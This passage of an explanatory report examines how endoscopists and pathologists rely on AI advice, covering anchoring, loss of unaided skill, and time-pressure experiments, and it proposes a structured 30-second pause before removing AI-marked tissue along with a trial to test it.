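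A simple calculation shows how much an endoscopist's independent judgement could help. Suppose she and the software are each right on 77% of polyps, there are only two possible diagnoses, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree on about 65% of polyps and be right on about 92% of those. If she repeated the software's label, they would agree on every polyp but be right on only 77%. The Montreal figures lie between these extremes, but that doesn't prove that the label influenced the endoscopists, because some polyps are hard for both people and software. A unit that adopts an agreement rule should have endoscopists give their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, to make agreement as informative as possible.

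The rule would mainly reduce laboratory work. It could also prevent some needless removals if endoscopists leave tiny polyps at the lower end of the bowel in place when both they and the software classify them as harmless. It wouldn't help with normal folds, because the software can't label them as normal.

### Teaching clinicians about bias

Teaching clinicians about anchoring would be simpler than changing the software or the order of work, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Bach and colleagues describe a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which medical students learned strategies for forcing themselves to think again. The trained students made no fewer diagnostic errors than the control group.

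Royce and colleagues argued in 2019 that studies of such teaching have methodological problems, including a limited set of biases and little resemblance to real clinical work. These problems are good reasons not to conclude that training can't work, but they aren't evidence that it does. Bach and colleagues also cite studies that found positive effects lasting up to eight weeks, including a 2015 study by Morewedge and colleagues, but add that evidence on long-term effects is scarce.

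A clinician who knows about anchoring still has to notice when it is happening, but a built-in step doesn't depend on this. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which interventions at the time of a decision improved diagnosis more than education did.

An hour of teaching about the particular system is probably more useful than an hour-long general lecture on bias. An endoscopist can learn how often her unit's software marks folds, how reliable a steady label is, and which of her own removals turned out to be normal lining. Knowing this corrects mistaken beliefs about the software, but probably doesn't correct anchoring itself.

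### Whether unaided skill survives

Asking clinicians to judge before they see the AI's output assumes that they can still judge well by themselves. A 2025 observational study from Poland by Budzyń and colleagues raised doubts about this. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

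The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The result is more worrying because the 19 endoscopists were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have come to depend on the boxes and searched less carefully without them.

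But other things may have changed at the same time. Critics, including Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 against 795, so the endoscopists may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Even with the software, endoscopists found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the software's help, or something else had lowered detection both with and without the software.

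Three months is also a short time for experienced endoscopists to lose a skill. They might instead have paid less attention on days without the software, which would be easier to reverse. The Norwegian trial described earlier is better suited to answering this question because its final phase is without the software.

The Polish study measured how many adenomas endoscopists found, not how well they recognised normal tissue, so it doesn't show whether routine use of the software makes them worse at dismissing a marked fold.

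Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring an independent assessment may help preserve diagnostic skill, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment. In colonoscopy, naming each lesion before viewing the label would give an endoscopist regular practice at diagnosis but not at finding lesions unaided. For that, she would also need to do some colonoscopies with the boxes switched off.

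## Time pressure, and what extra time achieves

Washing a marked spot, inflating the bowel and identifying the tissue all take time, and endoscopists often feel short of time. The image moves with the camera and the bowel, so a fold can move out of view while they are still thinking about it. The patient is often sedated, and other patients are waiting. Endoscopists can't easily postpone the decision, because that would mean a second procedure.

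The lack of a second chance favours removing doubtful tissue now. But removing tissue takes longer than leaving it, so an endoscopist whose list is running late may dismiss the AI's boxes more quickly. Time pressure could therefore lead to needless removals, missed polyps or both. The evidence on time pressure and AI advice comes from experiments at a computer, usually with a clock on the screen, so applying it to a live procedure takes some guesswork.

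### Pathologists against a countdown

The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is the most relevant because the participants were clinical staff doing a familiar task. Twenty-five pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

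Laboratories need to know the percentage of tumour cells in a sample because a genetic test can miss a mutation if there are too few. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for one common test. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and often far from the true percentage on the rest.

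| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Mean error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in the negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Accuracy improved overall with the AI, but part of that gain could be practice, because everyone did the unaided round first. Practice can't explain the differences between the two columns, since the researchers randomized whether participants started with the countdown.

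The rate of negative consultations was about 7% both with and without the countdown. But each condition had only 19 of them, so the true rate under time pressure could be anywhere from about half to nearly double the rate without it.

Hurried pathologists gave up correct answers about as often as before, but when they did, their mean error was 27.8 points, up from 19.4. Chance could explain this difference, because the errors varied a great deal from case to case. A simple comparison that treats the cases as independent gives a difference of about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to 21. Rosbach and colleagues reported the mean errors without a statistical test.

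The weights of 0.41 and 0.48 come from two separate regression models, and the researchers didn't test the difference between them either. They did test the rise in the normalised weight of advice, from 0.48 to 0.54, and it was statistically significant. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) gives nearly identical figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but it reports the same number of assessments and appears to analyse the same experiment rather than replicate it.

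Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring. There is another explanation, which is that people who have to hurry know less from their own inspection and have good reason to lean on the advice. If a pathologist's errors and the AI's are unbiased and unrelated, the most accurate weight to put on the AI's estimate is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{AI}}^2}$$

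where each σ is the typical size of the errors. The countdown increased the pathologists' unaided errors by about 13%, which increases the square by about 27%. If 0.41 was the right weight without a countdown, the right weight with one would be about 0.47. They used 0.48. So nearly the whole increase could be sensible, although nobody knows whether 0.41 was right to begin with.

The same experiment provides better evidence of a problem unrelated to time pressure, which is that participants moved their estimates towards the AI's even when the AI's was further from the truth. They moved less in those cases, so they could partly tell good advice from bad, but not well enough to ignore the bad advice.

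More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The normalised weight they gave it fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. Participants gave the AI more weight on images where they were more confident of their final answer. The countdown barely changed that confidence, which averaged 3.65 out of 5 without it and 3.63 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on each image differs from the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting. An endoscopist's time pressure is more like the laboratory's. She can look at a fold for another 20 seconds, but that leaves her less time for the rest of her work.

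### Giving people more seconds

Rastogi and colleagues tested extra time as a remedy in the experiment described earlier, in which 47 crowd workers predicted students' results with a model's help. The researchers allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and shuffled the order of the blocks. Participants could not move on until the time ran out.

In the eight important cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed with the model only about 10% of the time, however long they had. If those figures are right, extra time made participants better at spotting bad advice, not just more likely to disagree with the model.

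Collins doubts that the result is reliable. The researchers reported one statistical test, and it was barely significant. Disagreement rose by an estimated one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. They hadn't registered the analysis in advance, published the data or explained why they chose that test. Collins also suspects a mistake in the chart because the 10% figure seems so low to him. The sample was small too. Each participant saw two reversed predictions at each time limit, so each percentage is based on about 94 answers.

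Rastogi and colleagues then asked how to divide limited time among cases. Their policy gives more time to cases where the machine's confidence is low and less to cases where it is high. They show that this is the best use of the time if extra time never makes people less accurate when confidence is low and never makes them more accurate when it is high. The second assumption would hold if people mostly used the extra time to talk themselves out of right answers, but it is hard to accept for clinicians, who may well spot a high-confidence mistake on a second look.

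They tested the policy on 479 crowd workers, who predicted the results of 40 students. This time the participants saw three useful facts about each student that the model lacked, which gave them a real chance of correcting its predictions. The model was unsure about half of the students.

| Group | Seconds per student | Right when the model was wrong and unsure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
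| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Equal time | 18 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the model was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the model's confidence shown | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference when the model was wrong. Participants who got 25 seconds whenever the model was unsure did about as well on its mistakes as those who got 18 seconds for every case. People without the model got 61.8% of the same cases right in 25 seconds. That was enough time for many people to reach the right answer, but those shown a wrong prediction often didn't.

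The group that also saw a label of "low" or "high" confidence did about six points better, a statistically significant difference. Rastogi and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the time, because no group saw the label while getting equal time for every student. The label may account for the whole improvement. If so, displaying doubt would help more than slowing the procedure.

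None of the policies improved accuracy overall. Collins notes that wherever participants followed wrong predictions less, they also followed right ones less, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Unexpectedly, when participants had only 10 seconds for the students the model was confident about, they agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people came to distrust a model that seemed to need so much checking.

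When the model was wrong and *confident*, people working without its advice were right only 30% of the time. People often misjudged the same cases as the model, just as an endoscopist and her software can both misread a crumpled fold. Extra time is unlikely to help with such cases unless people use it to gather new evidence.

### Four studies that found no effect of time

If people adjust from an anchor step by step, those who have to stop sooner should end closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and couldn't confirm it. They registered their plans in advance and published their data, so two of Collins's criticisms of Rastogi and colleagues don't apply to these studies.

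In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint, such as that the river was shorter than a number twice its true length. Half had unlimited time, and the others had about two minutes for the whole list. The hints had a very large effect, with estimates about 1,600 km longer after high hints than after low ones. The gap was about 1,630 km under time pressure and 1,510 km without it, a difference well within chance.

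In the fourth study, 368 people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood and the top speed of a house cat, after seeing a high or low answer. One group had seven seconds per question and answered in 4.2 seconds on average, while the others took 9.9 seconds. Both groups anchored strongly and to about the same degree.

Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. This interval rules out a large effect, at least for this sort of question.

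The pooled figure is less decisive than it looks, because the other two studies found little or no anchoring for time pressure to strengthen. In one, 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, and the hints pushed their estimates away from the anchor. In the other, 60 people judged how many times the letter "b" appeared among "d"s, and the hints had no clear effect. The fourth study also excluded 52 people who missed the seven-second limit, who may have been the ones who would have kept adjusting the longest.

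Even so, two sizeable studies found strong anchoring and no sign that time pressure made it worse. This is a serious problem for the theory that people stay close to a suggestion because they run out of time while adjusting away from it. Röseler and colleagues reject that theory and suggest that people may instead move back and forth, in which case more time wouldn't reliably take them further from the anchor. They also think other researchers' work has refuted the rival theory, selective accessibility. Lieder and colleagues did find that people adjusted less when they were penalized for taking longer, but Röseler and colleagues question whether that task measured anchoring.

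### Hurry and reliance on machines

Studies of automated advice also give mixed results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to choose medicines for sick aliens. The screen showed the symptoms and rules participants needed to work out each answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

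In one experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either without a clock or with timers set to a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Those with timers could keep working on a puzzle after its time ran out. A best answer scored 1 and an inferior one 0.5.

| | Average score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Followed wrong or inferior advice, without and with timers |
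|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first follow much more of the bad advice. But their scores hardly fell, while the scores of people without AI dropped by 15 points out of 100. Relying on fairly good advice was a reasonable response to being short of time, even though it meant accepting more of the AI's mistakes. Under pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice followed less of the bad advice and scored about the same, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

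In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues alternated the timer on and off for the same 159 people. Participants relied on bad advice slightly more with the timer on, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast once it was off. If endoscopists do the same, a rushed start to the morning could affect patients later on the list, even when there is time to spare.

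In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants under time pressure relied more on the AI and became less accurate. They corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the advice was right, and gave up more correct answers when it was wrong. Other participants in the same experiment, who risked losing money, spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but didn't become more accurate. People who are worried about making a mistake may take longer without using the time well.

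Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on automated advice. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people search X-rays of luggage with and without an automated aid. Earlier research had suggested that people short of time would rely more on the aid, which could help if it was better at the task than they were. Time pressure brought no such benefit, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people relied less on automation when time was short.

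### Why the tasks give different answers

One difference is whether the suggestion carries information. In the river study, people learned from the hint only that the true length was higher or lower than some number. A student's predicted result or an estimate of tumour cells is real evidence, so someone who has had less time to look should give it more weight. That would explain why hurry changed how far people followed AI advice but not how far they followed the hints, even if hurry doesn't strengthen anchoring.

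Another factor is whether looking for longer reveals anything new. Thinking for another ten seconds won't tell someone the length of a river, but a person with a list of facts about a student, or an image full of cells, can learn more by reading or looking further. In colonoscopy, looking at a still fold reveals little after the first few seconds, but adding gas can show whether the fold is normal.

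It also matters whether people make their own judgement before seeing the advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Giving people less time to revise their answers usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they kept their first answers. Giving them less time before the first answer had no consistent effect. Hurried people may stay with whatever answer they have when time runs out. In the luggage experiments, an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment.

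A detection box carries some information and usually appears before the endoscopist has judged the spot. Her situation is therefore closest to that of the participants who saw the advice first, and they followed more bad advice when they were short of time. However, she can improve the view by washing, inflating or changing the light, whereas all the participants had to decide from the information they were given.

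### Where to spend the seconds

If a unit told its endoscopists to spend 10 more seconds on every box, the 27 false alarms in an average colonoscopy in the GI Genius recordings would add 4.5 minutes to each examination, or 45 minutes to a list of ten patients. Nearly all of that time would go on boxes that vanish in a fraction of a second and that endoscopists already ignore.

The endoscopist could instead spend 30 seconds on a marked spot only when she doubts it is a polyp but is about to remove it anyway. If this happens three times in an examination, it adds 1.5 minutes, or 15 minutes per list. The total added time is then a third of what it was before, while each doubtful spot gets three times as much attention.

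Three doubtful polyps per colonoscopy is probably a high estimate. In the pooled trials, endoscopists using the software found about 1.6 polyps per colonoscopy, so they can't often have been about to remove three doubtful ones. Pausing before *every* removal would take about 48 seconds on average, though it would take much longer in patients with many polyps.

The broader rule also covers endoscopists who feel no doubt, perhaps because a convincing box has removed it. Under a rule that applies only when she feels doubt, an endoscopist who is wrongly confident that a fold is a polyp would not stop to check. The pathologists gave more weight to the AI on images where they felt surer of their answers, and the countdown hardly affected how sure they felt. A unit could ask for a quick check before every removal of marked tissue, and the full 30 seconds if the check leaves any doubt. For an obvious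 polyp on a stalk, the check would take a second or two.

The AI's uncertainty is a poor trigger because a detection box doesn't show it. A diagnostic label shows some of it, but the endoscopists who judged GI Genius labels already resisted the ones that wavered, and a fold that reliably resembles a polyp may well get a steady label. The decision to cut is a better trigger because it comes just before the harm.

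The pause may add less time than it appears to. If removing a small polyp, retrieving it and labelling the pot takes two minutes, 30-second pauses add no time overall if they prevent at least one removal in four.

### What has to happen in a pause

Extra time alone did little to help the crowd workers in the larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. It may also do little for an endoscopist who simply waits, because she may spend the time looking for more signs of a polyp. In the video experiment by van Berkel and colleagues, endoscopists took longer over their wrong decisions than their right ones, probably because those clips were harder.

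A pause helps if it adds evidence that distinguishes folds from polyps. In the earlier worked example, 60 of the 1,040 marked patches were neoplastic and 980 were normal. The endoscopist removed all of them because she counted the AI's box as evidence twice. The table compares two kinds of pause, using invented figures for their effects.

| | Normal patches spared | Neoplastic patches left behind |
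|---|---|---|
| She adds gas, changes the light and looks again | 588 (60%) | 3 (5%) |
| She waits, and becomes more sceptical of every box | 294 (30%) | 18 (30%) |

If the benefit of removing a neoplasm is nine times the harm of removing normal tissue, the first pause prevents 588 units of harm and gives up 27 units of benefit. The second prevents 294 and gives up 162, which is still a net gain, but only because this endoscopist was removing far too much tissue. If the ratio were 19 to one, the second pause would prevent 294 units of harm but give up 342 units of benefit, so it would be worse than no pause. The first would still be clearly worthwhile.

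The inspection protocol described earlier already contains the most useful steps. For a 30-second pause, an endoscopist could shorten it to three:

1. She changes the view, by washing the spot, adding gas or switching the light.
2. She looks for one feature that would show the tissue to be normal, such as a regular surface pattern that continues across the edge of the marked area.
3. She tells the nurse what she now thinks it is, before deciding whether to remove it.

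The nurse could start the pause by asking "Gas?" when the endoscopist reaches for the forceps. The prompt should come from someone else because people who have been working fast may not slow down by themselves, as the alien puzzles showed. The nurse's question also works when the endoscopist feels no doubt.

The pause should have a time limit. If she is still unsure after 30 seconds, another minute of looking at the same view is unlikely to help. She should then decide by weighing the chance of a neoplasm against the harm of removal, and take a photograph so that a colleague can review the case later. Removing the tissue at that point may be reasonable caution, since the pause is meant to prevent removals she would no longer choose after a better look.

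As in the full protocol, the diagnostic label should stay hidden until the pause is over. In the experiment with photographs of meals, participants waited 30 seconds before they saw the suggestion, and this wait reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. A pause after a detection box has appeared is a different and probably weaker remedy.

### Testing a pause in live colonoscopy

A trial would have to separate the effect of extra time from the effect of what the endoscopist does with it. One group of patients would have standard colonoscopies. In a second group, the endoscopist would wait 30 seconds before removing any marked tissue she was unsure about, without touching the controls. In a third, she would use the same 30 seconds to add gas, change the light and name the tissue. If only the third group had fewer removals of normal lining, the benefit would come from the new evidence. If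 the second group did equally well, the delay alone would be enough.

The trial should assign whole lists, rather than single patients, to each method, because an endoscopist who pauses for one patient may keep doing so for the next. Pathologists would examine the specimens without knowing which group they came from, and the researchers would count normal lining separately from harmless polyps.

In the Danish study of GI Genius, pathologists reported about nine normal specimens per 100 colonoscopies. Detecting a fall by half would take about 520 colonoscopies in each group, according to the audit formula given earlier, and more if results vary between lists or endoscopists. A few large units working together could manage this. They would also need to compare the number of adenomas removed per colonoscopy, because a pause that spares normal folds is not worthwhile if it also makes endoscopists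 dismiss real polyps.
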